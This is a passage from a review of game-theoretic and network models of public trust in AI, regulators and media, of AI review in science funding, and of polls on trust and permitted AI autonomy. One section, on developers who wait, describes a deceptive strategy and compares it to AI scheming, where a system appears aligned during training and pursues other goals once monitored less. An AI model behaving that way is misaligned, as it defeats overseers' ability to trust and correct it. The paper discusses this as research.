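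In the model, an unsafe developer pays v whenever someone uses its product, whether or not the user checks. Real regulators miss some violations, so v is best read as the average penalty. If safety costs 1 and a regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 10 to deter violations.

### Three long-run regimes

Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes in which all users act alike and all developers act alike. An outcome is stable if the population returns to it after a few members try something else. Which outcomes are stable depends on the penalty and on whether unsafe AI does net harm.

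| | Unsafe AI harms users (μ < 0) | Unsafe AI is still useful (μ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty below the cost of safety | Unsafe systems that nobody uses | Unsafe systems that everyone uses |
| Penalty above the cost of safety | Either unsafe systems that nobody uses or safe systems that everyone uses, depending on the starting point | Safe systems that everyone uses |

The worked example is in the top left. Once most users have stopped checking, developers become unsafe. Users then lose 0.8 per round and eventually stop using AI. A developer who then makes a safe product still pays 1 for safety and sells nothing, while an unsafe developer breaks even, so nobody has a reason to change first.

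A strong penalty does not always free a society from this trap, because it applies only to products that people use. Suppose the penalty is 1.5, safety still costs 1, and some people refuse AI while the rest use it without checking. Developers then gain from safety only if more than two-thirds of people use AI. If users always check, the threshold falls to just over a quarter. Checking therefore matters most when people are deciding whether to adopt a distrusted technology.

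In the good regime, everyone uses AI and nobody checks it. The formulas suggest that complete trust is safe if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, and dangerous otherwise. The paper's advice that users should not fully trust AI systems or their developers seems to contradict this, but it is still sensible for users who don't know how large the penalty is or whether anyone enforces it.

### Three ways of running the game

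Bashir and colleagues analysed the game in three ways. The first used populations of 100 users and 100 developers, in which chance can help a poor strategy spread. The second treated the populations as infinite, which removes chance. In the third, users and developers learned from their own results, as in reinforcement learning, instead of copying one another. In all three, cheap checking favoured safe and widely used systems, while expensive checking with weak penalties led to unsafe systems that most users refused.

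The analyses give different results for the cases in between. In the infinite-population simulations, the cost of safety was 0.5 and the penalty was only 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers became safe and "give up after a bad record" was the most common strategy. When it was 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed, developers took advantage and users became vigilant again. When it was 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and most users then refused AI.

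In the first of these cases, developers became safe even though the penalty was below the cost of safety, because unsafe developers kept losing customers. But if checking has any cost, the equilibrium analysis has no stable state in which developers are safe and users still check. A very low cost of checking may therefore only delay the drift towards complete trust.

In the finite populations, the two threshold strategies were the most common when the cost of a check was below about 0.2. They lost this advantage as the cost rose, but making them available increased the use of AI at every checking cost tested. Under strong penalties, most users adopted AI without checking.

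Safe development survived more easily in the learning simulations. With the same penalty of 0.1 and a checking cost of 1, enough users still followed "trust after a good record" to keep most developers safe. At a cost of 2, checking died out, and so did safe development. But when users and developers tried random strategies 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2. Random experiments keep a few checkers in the population, and in this set-up about 11% is enough to give safe development the higher payoff if nobody refuses AI. When learners switched strategies faster and experimented less, safe development disappeared at a cost of only 1. A public whose members differ in how much they check may therefore be safer than a uniform one, even if some members check more than is in their own interest.

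### Developers who wait

In this game, a developer can't behave well at first and then cut corners once users become less watchful. The strategy "Trust after a good record" therefore carries no risk of betrayal, because users who follow it discover an unsafe developer in the first round. Real developers, however, can change their products after earning a good reputation.

Perret and colleagues include a deceptive strategy in their games between two equal players. A deceiver cooperates until its partner starts to trust it, then cheats until the partner happens to check. They compare this with scheming, in which an AI system seems aligned with human goals during training but pursues other goals once people monitor it less closely.

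The damage depends on how often trusting partners still check. In a 50-round game where trust begins after three rounds, a deceiver can expect to cheat for about four rounds if the partner checks 25% of the time, and about 21 rounds if the partner checks 4% of the time.

Perret and colleagues simulated games in which players sometimes made mistakes. Reducing checking from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but raised it in games with less temptation to cheat. Checking less has an advantage when people make honest mistakes, because a partner who checks everything may retaliate for a single mistake and start a cycle of revenge, while one who trusts may never notice the mistake. The best level of trust therefore depends on how much the other side would gain by betraying it.

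### Who makes regulators enforce the rules?

*Trust or Check?* treats the penalty as a parameter. An earlier model, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), makes regulators players with their own interests. In this one-shot game, a user adopts or refuses an AI system, a developer makes it safe or unsafe, and a regulator enforces the rules or doesn't. The model treats trust and adoption as the same act, so users cannot adopt a system and also monitor it.

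The regulator's funding depends on people adopting AI, for example through taxes on sales. In the paper's main examples, adoption gives the regulator a payoff of 4 and enforcement costs it 0.5. If users adopt whether or not the regulator enforces, a regulator that enforces earns at most 3.5, while one that does nothing earns 4. Regulators therefore copy those that do nothing, and developers have no reason to pay for safety, however large the official fine.

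A government can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this can produce a cycle. Regulators enforce the rules, so developers become safe. Regulators then have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe developers return.

Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does nothing then gets no funding, while one that enforces earns 3.5 if developers are safe and all users are willing to adopt on this condition. The enforcing regulator still covers its costs if only one user in eight is willing. If safety costs the developer 0.5 and the fine is 1.5, developers do better by building safely when more than a third of all encounters, including those without a sale, involve both a willing user and an active regulator.

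Users' trust is not enough to motivate the regulator when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 even when every user would reward it with their trust, unless the government adds a large enough reward. Conditional trust can then reduce the use of AI that would have been worth using despite being unsafe. Enforcement is likely to be expensive for advanced AI, because regulators need computing power and experts that AI companies also want.

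In *Trust AI Regulation?*, users judge the regulator, while in the later *Trust or Check?*, they check the developer. The earlier game is closer to how the public could act, since few people can test an AI system but many could learn that a regulator has a poor record. However, it assumes that users learn the regulator's record accurately and without effort.

### Paying for accurate news

Somebody has to find out how regulators and developers behave. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators as a fourth group of players. Commentators can pay to investigate, which always gives the right answer, or guess. Guessing is wrong with probability p, and a wrong answer costs a commentator both the reputation it would have gained from a correct one (b) and a further loss of reputation (w). If every user follows the commentators'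 advice, investigating pays when

p(b + w) > cost of investigating

If b is 3, w is 1 and half of all guesses are wrong, investigating is worth up to 2. The paper uses investigation costs of 0.5 and 5, so commentators with these incentives would investigate at the lower cost and guess at the higher one.

The results depend on whom the commentators investigate. When they reliably reported on developers, developers made safe products, users adopted them, and regulators stopped enforcing the rules. Balabanova and colleagues call this a form of "soft" regulation. Safety then depends on the press, because no regulator would be enforcing the rules if newspapers cut their investigative staff. When commentators reported on regulators, regulators kept enforcing the rules under a wide range of conditions, but not when enforcement was very expensive and unsafe AI was still useful.

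Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, leave out the regulator. They cite a Google search feature that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in 2024. Google changed the feature after the answer spread on social media and then in the press. In their game, users can adopt every product, refuse every product, pay for reports that are right with probability q, or follow free reports that are no better than a coin toss.

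If everyone follows the paid reports, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Safe development therefore pays only if

(2q − 1)b_c > c

With the earlier benefit of 4 and safety cost of 1, reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time and users who don't pay for them adopt every product, about 31% of users need to follow the reports.

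But as with checking, users have little reason to pay for news once all developers are safe. A user who adopts everything gets the full benefit, while one who pays for reports bears their cost and sometimes avoids a good product because of a false alarm. In the simulations, cooperation between users and developers collapsed when reports were too inaccurate, or when news or safety cost too much. Cheap, accurate information helps in all these games.

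The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote all six game papers, from *Trust AI Regulation?* to *Trust or Check?*, and the games share many assumptions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be. None of the six papers uses payoffs fitted to data on actual users, developers or regulators.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game between users, developers and regulators. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o played the three roles in some runs, and three copies of Mistral Large played them in others. The researchers told each agent its role and the payoffs, and the agents could not communicate.

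In single-round games, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o agents trusted more and followed the rules more, even when enforcement was so expensive that the theory predicts failure. Games between Mistral agents mostly ended with users refusing AI, developers making unsafe products and regulators not enforcing the rules, even when enforcement was cheap and the theory predicts success.

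Over ten rounds without conditional trust, GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative but cooperated less over time, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral, trust and cooperation fell and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a lenient regulator, both models mostly produced the outcome with no trust and no safety.

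These experiments provide little evidence about how people would behave, because the choice of model could reverse the result. They are also poor evidence about current AI systems, since both models are several generations old. Balabanova and colleagues used the same two models in their four-player game. Their prompt listed 16 possible outcomes, with each player's payoffs, and told the agent to output only its choice. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, as the theory predicts. But agents that have to answer at once may be reacting to the wording or to patterns in their training data rather than working out what the payoffs imply.

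### What happens to the limit on autonomy

Under the general claim, A ≤ g(T, S), more trust allows more autonomy. In these games, trust can also change how the system behaves. In the worked example, unsafe development becomes profitable if more than 84% of users stop checking. That figure is a limit on how much unchecked use a society can safely allow, not on how much it does allow. Users can exceed it without noticing, because a developer's product may look fine until after they stop checking.

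The games can't test whether public trust limits autonomy, because none of them has a separate variable for autonomy. Users can adopt or refuse an AI system, and in *Trust or Check?* they can also decide how often to check it. If autonomy means freedom from checking, and trust means checking less, then autonomy rises with trust by definition. The games would also treat an AI that suggests a treatment the same as one that prescribes it if users checked both equally often.

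In a game about permitted autonomy, users or governments would choose whether to approve each of a system's actions in advance, review a sample afterwards, or do neither. The harm from a mistake would depend on that choice. Trust could then be defined as what people expect of the developer, separate from how often they check. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists delegation to AI and the regulation of AI as separate research directions. It also points out that existing models of AI development and regulation neglect the social context, including how far users trust the systems.

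## Models of public trust changing over time

The users in those games copy whoever is doing better, but they don't hear about scandals from friends or stay angry about past ones. Two models from 2026 add influences of this kind. One describes how trust in the institutions that govern AI spreads through a social network and interacts with public controversies. The other describes a science-funding agency that replaces human reviewers with AI while scientists and the public decide how to respond.

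### Trust and controversy in a network

The network model joins two older ideas. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion, people move towards the views of those they listen to, but a settled view of their own always pulls them back. In a Hawkes process, each event makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here the events are controversies about AI, such as a row over a biased benefits system. The two update equations are

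T(t+1) = M·W·T(t) + (I − M)·T₀ + B·C(t)

C(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i)·[α·T(i) + β·C(i)], summed over every past step i from 0 to t

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(t) | Each person's trust at step t |
| C(t) | How intense the controversy seems to each person at step t |
| W | Who listens to whom; the weights each person gives to others add up to 1 |
| M | How open each person is to other people's views, from 0 to 1 (the original notation is A, which here means permitted autonomy) |
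| I | The identity matrix, so that I − M is the weight each person gives to their own settled view |
| T₀ | Each person's settled view |
| B | How each person's trust reacts to controversy; a negative entry means that controversy lowers trust |
| μ | Controversy that arises without any particular trigger |
| γ | How much of the past carries over from one step to the next |
| α | How strongly trust feeds controversy |
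| β | How strongly controversy feeds more controversy |

People don't need to remember every past event to compute the sum in the second equation, because a running total H is enough. At each step, the new total is γH + αT + βC, and controversy is always μ + H. If γ is 0.6, an event keeps 60% of its direct weight after one step and about 22% after three.

### When a shock fades

Suppose a scandal pushes trust and controversy away from their resting levels. For a single person, the model multiplies the two deviations at each step by the matrix

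[[a, b], [α, γ+β]]

where a is the person's openness and b is their reaction to controversy. For a whole population, M·W replaces a, B replaces b, and the matrix has two rows for each person. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular combinations of the deviations. Shocks fade if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size. If the largest is above 1, even a small shock grows.

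With a = 0.6, b = −0.3, α = 0.1, γ = 0.6 and β = 0.45, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.97. If a scandal raises controversy by 1 unit, controversy climbs to about 1.08 after three steps, then slowly fades to 0.26 after 50. Raising β to 0.50 increases the largest eigenvalue to about 1.03, and the same scandal's controversy grows to more than five times its original size after 50 steps. The boundary between fading and growth is at β = 0.475, so a small change in how eagerly the media follow one controversy with another can determine whether the public calms down.

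The stable case is odd, though, because controversy fades only by lowering trust. On its own, controversy would grow by 5% a step, since γ + β = 1.05. But with α positive, lower trust produces less controversy, in effect because people who no longer expect anything better stop being outraged.

If the settled view is 0.5 and background controversy is 0.1, the system with β = 0.45 comes to rest at an even odder point, with controversy at 3.6 and trust at −2.2. The equations are linear and do not keep trust within a sensible range, and the paper lists this linearity among the model's limitations. The eigenvalues correctly describe whether a shock fades in these equations, but a real public's trust would reach the bottom of any survey scale long before it reached the resting point.

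### Does trust feed controversy?

A positive α means that more trust leads to more controversy. The paper describes the opposite effect, in which controversies erode trust and lost trust makes further controversies more likely or more severe. That would require a negative α, but the paper's table of symbols restricts α to values between 0 and 1. One could still defend a positive α, since a scandal at a respected hospital is bigger news than one at a company people already distrust.

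The sign of α matters a great deal. The table below shows the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value for each sign, with the other numbers unchanged from the one-person example.

| β | Trust feeds controversy (α = 0.1) | Distrust feeds controversy (α = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.15 |

If distrust feeds controversy, the boundary falls from β = 0.475 to 0.325. A regulator who got the sign of this effect wrong could think public trust was stable when the next scandal would make it collapse.

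The simulations published with the model do not settle the matter. In the simulation meant to illustrate collapse, every entry of B is positive, so controversies raise trust. Past the boundary, trust grows without limit alongside controversy instead of collapsing. The links between trust and controversy are also so weak in these simulations that the boundary falls almost exactly where γ + β reaches 1, the point at which controversy would grow without limit on its own. Trust therefore has almost no influence on whether the simulated system is stable.

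Experiments on people also bear on whether those with high trust lose more of it when something goes wrong. In *How Can I Trust You?*, participants rated their trust before and after an automated system failed, either early on or later, when trust had built up. Trust fell by about 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Equal percentages mean a larger absolute loss for people who start with more trust. A 33% fall takes one person from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.3 to 0.2. In the network model, by contrast, the immediate loss is b times the controversy, however much trust the person had. Letting the loss grow with trust would be closer to this experiment, and it would give high trust a weakness that doesn't depend on α.

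Established trust may also be harder to damage, as the surveys on nuclear power and food suggested. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* reviews earlier work and reports that new information changes people's judgements of one another less as their relationship consolidates. In the model, this would mean a smaller b for a trusted agency, and perhaps a negative α if its supporters also refuse to spread the story. But much of this evidence concerns trust between people, who may be less forgiving of an AI system.

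Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, give a reason to expect that. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, people generalised the failures of government AI more broadly than human failures. When an algorithm makes a mistake, people expect other algorithms to do the same, so one failure can make them suspicious of unrelated systems. This supports the model's use of a single level of controversy for AI governance as a whole, and it is a plausible source of a high β. It leaves the sign of α open, because the studies did not measure whether trusting people object more strongly to a failure.

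### Fragile high trust and stable low trust

The model's most surprising implication is that high trust can be unstable and low trust stable. People's settled views (T₀) and background controversy (μ) determine the level at which trust comes to rest, but they do not appear in the matrix, so they do not affect whether trust returns to that level after a shock. That depends on openness, reactions, memory and feedback.

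The next table compares two imaginary societies, each treated as one person. In both, a = 0.6, b = −0.3 and γ = 0.6, and distrust increases controversy (α = −0.1).

| | High trust, fragile | Low trust, stable |
|---|---|---|
| Settled view (T₀) | 0.875 | 0.275 |
| Background controversy (μ) | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| How strongly controversy feeds itself (β) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trust at rest | 0.80 | 0.20 |
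| Controversy at rest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Steps for a shock to halve | About 33 | About 4 |

Each shock lasts about eight times as long in the first society as in the second, so another scandal is likely to arrive before people have got over the last one. If β rose from 0.30 to 0.35, shocks would stop fading altogether. In the second society, people expect little of AI and its overseers, and each scandal soon passes. The first society would still look better in an opinion poll, because trust there is four times as high and controversy is no worse.

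The paper points out that stability is not a virtue in itself. A benefits system that treats people unfairly can be very stable if the people it harms have no way to make themselves heard. High trust can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to how well the institution performs.

In the experiment in *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants worked with an AI that made errors for a while and then stopped. Their joint performance with the AI and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their self-reported trust did not. Experiments are short, so trust might have recovered later. Still, a government that tracked only how much people used a system could wrongly conclude from renewed use that the public trusted it again.

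### Echo chambers and influencers

Who listens to whom in a population could also affect stability. Early simulations with ten people compared a random network, two groups whose members mostly listen to their own group, and a network in which everyone gives about 80% of their attention to a single opinion leader. The two groups settled at different levels of trust. The two-group network also became unstable at a slightly lower level of feedback than the random one, while the network with an opinion leader tolerated the most feedback. The paper originally concluded that echo chambers make trust more fragile.

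The latest version is more cautious, proving only that the network has a limited effect on the eigenvalues when memory and self-feeding controversy are strong compared with people's openness to one another. The network still affects who ends up trusting, so measures against echo chambers might reduce polarisation without making trust much more stable. The proof does not hold if γ + β is close to the openness of the most open person, or if trust and controversy strongly influence each other. Two publics with the same media but different friendships could then fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

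### What it would take to fit the model to data

Nobody has yet fitted this model to data, and its parameter values are theoretical. Fitting it would require repeated measurements of the same people's trust, a record of controversies over the same period, and some idea of who listens to whom.

Social media could supply a long series of trust measurements. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on Reddit posts labeled by crowdworkers and applied them to 230,576 posts from 39 forums between 2022 and 2025. Trust and distrust were nearly balanced throughout, with trust slightly ahead, and they shifted around major model releases. The series can help test whether trust moves at all, but it is nearly flat, so it contains little information about how shocks fade. It also covers only people who chose to post, and it measures their trust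 in generative AI, whereas T in the model is trust in the institutions that govern it.

Controversy is hard to count because organisations define an AI incident differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares their definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm or an infringement of rights. The AI Incident Database also includes alleged harm and near misses. AIAAIC requires the event to become public and to be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. C in the model is the controversy that people perceive, so AIAAIC's definition fits it best. The OECD's definition would include a harmful error that nobody hears about, which could not affect public trust, but exclude a false rumour, which might affect it greatly.

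A complete list of events would not show how strongly people react to them. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports an experiment on health advice from generative AI. When earlier users said that the AI had done better than expected, participants viewed it more favourably on average, were more willing to use it and saw less risk. The size of these effects varied with how much the media had amplified the issue and which kind of model gave the advice. The model's B would therefore need to vary with the coverage rather than stay fixed for each person.

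Researchers could find the sign of α by comparing how much controversy followed similar failures at trusted and distrusted agencies. Comparing scandals without matching the failures would not work, because a distrusted agency may make more mistakes.

The model also has no variable for autonomy. Applying it to the claim that trust limits autonomy would require adding a rule such as A ≤ g(T, S), where A is autonomy and S is the stakes. If governments adjusted permission quickly, the high-trust society would allow more autonomy but might repeatedly withdraw it after scandals. Autonomy should probably also affect trust, since a system that acts without approval has more opportunities to cause a scandal. The paper proposes adding a variable for audits, transparency rules and other interventions that would reduce β, but this would represent what overseers do about controversy, not how much they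 let an AI system do.

### An agency that replaces its reviewers

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) comes closer to treating autonomy as a separate variable. In its model, people come to see the awarding of research grants as politically directed. Scientists who normally review one another's proposals can carry on as usual, refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. The agency can use AI to review proposals and can raise reviewers' pay. AI review is hypothetical for now, because the main American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, prohibit AI in peer review.

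Members of the public accept AI review, reject it publicly, or litigate to stop it. Both scientists and the public copy strategies with higher payoffs, as in the games between users and developers. The agency instead follows a fixed rule that responds to its workload.

The rule starts from how much AI review the agency needs:

required AI = (r + 1.5p) / 0.7, up to a maximum of 0.85

Here r is the share of scientists who refuse to review and p is the share who flood the agency. Flooding by everyone would add 1.5 times the normal number of proposals, and AI at full deployment could do 70% as much reviewing as all the human reviewers together. The agency then moves its actual deployment, φ, towards this requirement:

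φ(next) = φ + 0.012(f × required AI − φ) − 0.04 × max(s − 0.18, 0) × φ

where f, between 0 and 1, is how much of the requirement the agency can afford, and s is the share of the public that litigates. The numbers are Ray's default values.

The last term is the only place where the public affects deployment directly. It is zero until more than 18% of the public litigates. Even then, it does not stop the AI. If the agency needs the maximum and can afford it, deployment settles at

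φ = 0.0102 / (0.012 + 0.04 × max(s − 0.18, 0))

which is about 0.41 when half the public litigates and 0.23 when everybody does. People who reject AI review without going to court have no direct effect on it.

### How the public makes its choice

Ray tracks two kinds of legitimacy, each from 0 to 1. Institutional legitimacy (L) is the agency's authority, and AI-review legitimacy (L_A) is the standing of its automated reviews. The payoffs for accepting and rejecting AI review are

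accept: 0.45L_A + 0.20L − 0.35(1 − L_A)φ − 0.15G

reject: 0.50(1 − L_A)φ + 0.25G + 0.15r − 0.18

where G is how politicised funding seems, 0.55 by default. Rejection pays better when the agency uses a lot of AI that people don't regard as legitimate. Litigation depends on similar things, but it costs 0.25 instead of 0.18 and works better when others are also objecting.

With these defaults, deployment at 0.85 and no scientists refusing, the payoffs at the two extremes are:

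| The public's choice | Legitimacy is gone and everyone rejects | Legitimacy is complete and everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | −0.38 | 0.57 |
| Reject | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Litigate | 0.26 | −0.13 |

Universal rejection and universal acceptance of AI review are both stable, because anyone who switches to the opposite choice does worse. Litigation is not the best choice in either case, so a distrustful public in this model moves away from the one action that could restrain the agency.

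### What happens in each scenario

In the baseline, scientists find that flooding the agency with extra proposals benefits them more than refusing to review. All of them end up flooding while still reviewing as usual, so the workload rises to 2.5 times its normal level. The agency would need AI deployment of 2.14 to keep up, but the maximum is 0.85. Deployment reaches that maximum and stays there. Nearly the whole public comes to reject it, and both kinds of legitimacy fall to zero. Litigation starts at 15% of the public, below the level at which it has any effect, and then declines, and the restraint in the deployment rule never operates.

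Ray's "transparent rollout" scenario changes only the rate at which public acceptance rebuilds the legitimacy of AI review, raising it from 0.055 to 0.10, as might happen if the agency consulted people and explained its system. The "resistance cascade" scenario instead makes funding seem more politicised (0.75) and lowers the career penalty for refusing to review from 0.30 to 0.22.

| | Baseline | Transparent rollout | Resistance cascade |
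|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists do | Flood | Flood | Refuse to review |
| Legitimacy of both kinds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI deployment | 0.85 | 0.85 | About 0.06 |
| Workload divided by capacity | 1.57 | 1.57 | About 24 |
| What stops the agency using more AI | The ceiling | The ceiling | Lack of money |

One number makes such a difference because it determines whether legitimacy falls early on. At the start, 65% of the public accepts AI review, 20% rejects it and 15% litigates, while 20% of scientists refuse to review. If these shares stayed fixed, AI-review legitimacy would drift down from 0.60 to about 0.30 in the baseline but hold at about 0.62 with the transparent rollout. In the baseline, the early decline makes acceptance less attractive, so fewer people accept and legitimacy falls further.

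In the resistance cascade, the agency raises pay to win back its reviewers, which drains the budget that AI review also depends on. People may also see emergency pay as a bribe, and in a politicised setting that damages the agency's legitimacy. At the pay level in this scenario, the bribe effect alone lowers legitimacy by about 0.11 per step, while repair can raise it by at most 0.035.

### Capacity without legitimacy

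Ray's main conclusion is that an agency's capacity and its legitimacy can fail independently. If all scientists keep reviewing but also flood the agency, AI can clear the work only if

capacity of AI at full deployment × maximum deployment ≥ 1.5

This condition does not include legitimacy. With a maximum of 0.85, the AI would need a capacity of about 1.76, two and a half times Ray's default of 0.7. Better AI could therefore clear the backlog while the public continued to reject every decision, leaving what Ray calls a "zombie" institution. The default is probably too low for systems that can read proposals in minutes, so this outcome is more relevant than it appears in the baseline. The transparent rollout, by contrast, fully restores legitimacy but does not reduce the backlog.

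Chance can also cause legitimacy to vary when AI deployment does not. Ray ran the baseline 100 times with 400 simulated scientists and 400 simulated members of the public, each of whom occasionally copied someone else. Every run started from the same conditions, but legitimacy recovered fully in 38 and collapsed in 62. AI deployment was 0.85 in all of them, so an observer could not tell from the agency's level of AI use whether the public accepted it.

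Those frequencies depend on how the simulation models chance. When Ray used a coarser method that redraws everyone's strategy at each step, 49 runs ended with both capacity and legitimacy intact and 16 ended as zombies. Neither outcome occurred when individuals copied one another. Capacity separates from legitimacy under both methods, but neither method predicts what share of agencies would survive.

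### What this means for the claim that trust limits autonomy

If AI deployment stands for permitted autonomy and legitimacy stands for trust, autonomy in the baseline reaches its maximum and stays there with trust at zero. This contradicts all three readings of the claim that trust limits autonomy: that autonomy falls in proportion to trust, that trust sets an upper limit on autonomy, and that autonomy ends once distrust passes a threshold.

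Ray's model is a theoretical counterexample to the claim that trust limits autonomy. It isn't evidence about real agencies, because its deployment rule assumes that the agency ignores a distrustful public. But the assumption is coherent, and Utah's medical licensing board was in much the same position over Doctronic. A general claim that trust limits autonomy therefore needs to specify how distrust influences whoever grants permission. The agency in Ray's model answers to no voters, and its budget refills at the same rate whatever the public thinks.

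In Ray's simulations, litigation almost disappears when its cost to an individual is above about 0.28, but about 97% of the public ends up litigating when the cost is 0.02 and people coordinate easily. Laws that determine who can sue, and at what expense, could therefore affect AI autonomy more than a change in public opinion.

Scientists have more power than the public because the agency needs their work. At the starting level of legitimacy and baseline pay, refusal to review starts to spread on its own once about 40% of scientists refuse. If legitimacy falls to zero, 28% is enough. A loss of legitimacy can therefore restrain AI indirectly, by encouraging a boycott that exhausts the budget. Public rejection alone was not enough to cause the low deployment in the resistance cascade, since the same rejection in the baseline leaves deployment at 0.85 when the budget lasts. Comparing the cascade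 only with the transparent rollout would hide this, because legitimacy and AI use are both high in the rollout and both low in the cascade, as they would be if trust limited autonomy directly.

Ray also tested versions with more direct links. In the most connected one, low legitimacy restricts AI deployment and slows the refilling of the budget, and the backlog erodes legitimacy. When legitimacy collapses, deployment falls to 0.607. Autonomy therefore depends on trust in this version, but an agency that nobody regards as legitimate still uses 71% as much AI as the original version allowed. How far deployment falls depends on how strong a link the modeller chooses. Two of the added links also changed the baseline's outcome from collapse to recovery, so the default settings lie close to the boundary between the two outcomes.

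### Measuring Ray's parameters

Ray's model is not fitted to data either. Ray asks for surveys of how reviewers respond to pay with and without politicised funding, which would help distinguish scientists whom the agency could pay to return from those who refuse on principle. Ray also asks for studies that track trust after an agency introduces automated review, and for historical records of how many people had to join a boycott, open letter or lawsuit before it spread.

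The 18% threshold for litigation and the rate at which lawsuits reduce deployment matter most for permitted autonomy, but Ray gives both only medium priority for calibration. Researchers could estimate them from public agencies that people have sued over automated decisions. For each agency, they would record how much it automated before the case, how many people joined the case, and how much human review returned afterwards. They would need to include agencies that kept their systems running, because counting only successful lawsuits would exaggerate the power of the courts.

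Some of Ray's assumptions may soon be easier to check. The National Institutes of Health now limits each lead researcher to six applications a year because AI has made proposals much easier to write. This is the flooding that Ray models, and it can happen without protest. When Ray tested different motives, protest and ordinary ambition led to the same final state. A rise in applications is therefore poor evidence that scientists distrust an agency. Refusals to review would be more informative, provided that researchers could distinguish a boycott from a lack of time.

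## Surveys of what people would let AI do

To test the models described so far, researchers need to ask the same people how much they trust AI and how much autonomy they would allow it. Many surveys measure only one of these. If one poll finds that 40% of adults trust AI and another finds that 40% would let it approve loans alone, the two groups could be the same people, which would suggest that trust and permitted autonomy are closely related, or they might not overlap at all.

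### How much Americans trust AI

Recent American polls put trust anywhere from 15% to 50%, partly because they ask about different things. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026 and found that 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked instead about the leaders of AI companies and found that only 24% of adults had "a lot of" or "some" trust in them. Six months earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found that 21% of nearly 1,400 adults trusted AI itself most or almost all of the time, as BusinessGhana reported.

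Anthropic (2026) sponsored a much larger survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology. Anthropic sells AI, but this result does not favor it. A few months earlier, the AI policy group Fathom (2025) conducted 2,036 interviews and found that 50% trusted tech companies on AI governance.

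The last column of the table shows what Mohsin and colleagues' formula gives for the earlier task, where D = 0.7, if each share is treated as T.

| Poll | What people judged | Share who trust | Autonomy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Tech companies, on AI governance | 50% | 0.65 |
| Rutgers University, July–August 2026 | AI, to act in the public interest | 46% | 0.62 |
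| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | 0.47 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | AI, most or almost all of the time | 21% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | AI companies, to decide about AI | 15% | 0.41 |

None of these shares is really a value of T, because a share does not show how strongly people trust or distrust AI.

Two of the polls even produced opposite rankings of companies and the federal government. Fathom found more trust in tech companies (50%) than in the federal government (35%), whereas Anthropic found less trust in AI companies (15%) than in the federal government (20%). "Tech companies" include firms that people know for phones and search engines, and one poll asked about governing AI well while the other asked about deciding how to develop it. The samples differed too, so the two polls can't show which of these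 differences led to the opposite rankings.

### What Americans would permit

In a Rutgers University survey, fewer than one in ten adults said they would let AI decide alone whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement. For hiring, 34% would accept AI as an assistant without the final say, and 26% would accept this for parole.

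At least 36% of adults have confidence in AI but would still withhold the final decision from it, even if everyone who would let AI decide alone is among the 46% with confidence in it. This is consistent with trust setting an upper limit on autonomy, but the figures cannot show whether low trust rules out high autonomy, because so few people chose high autonomy.

Most polls measure support for regulation rather than what people would let AI do, and that support barely follows trust in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Democrats were then 12 points less likely than Republicans to have confidence in AI, but only 5 points more likely to want strict regulation (62% versus 57%).

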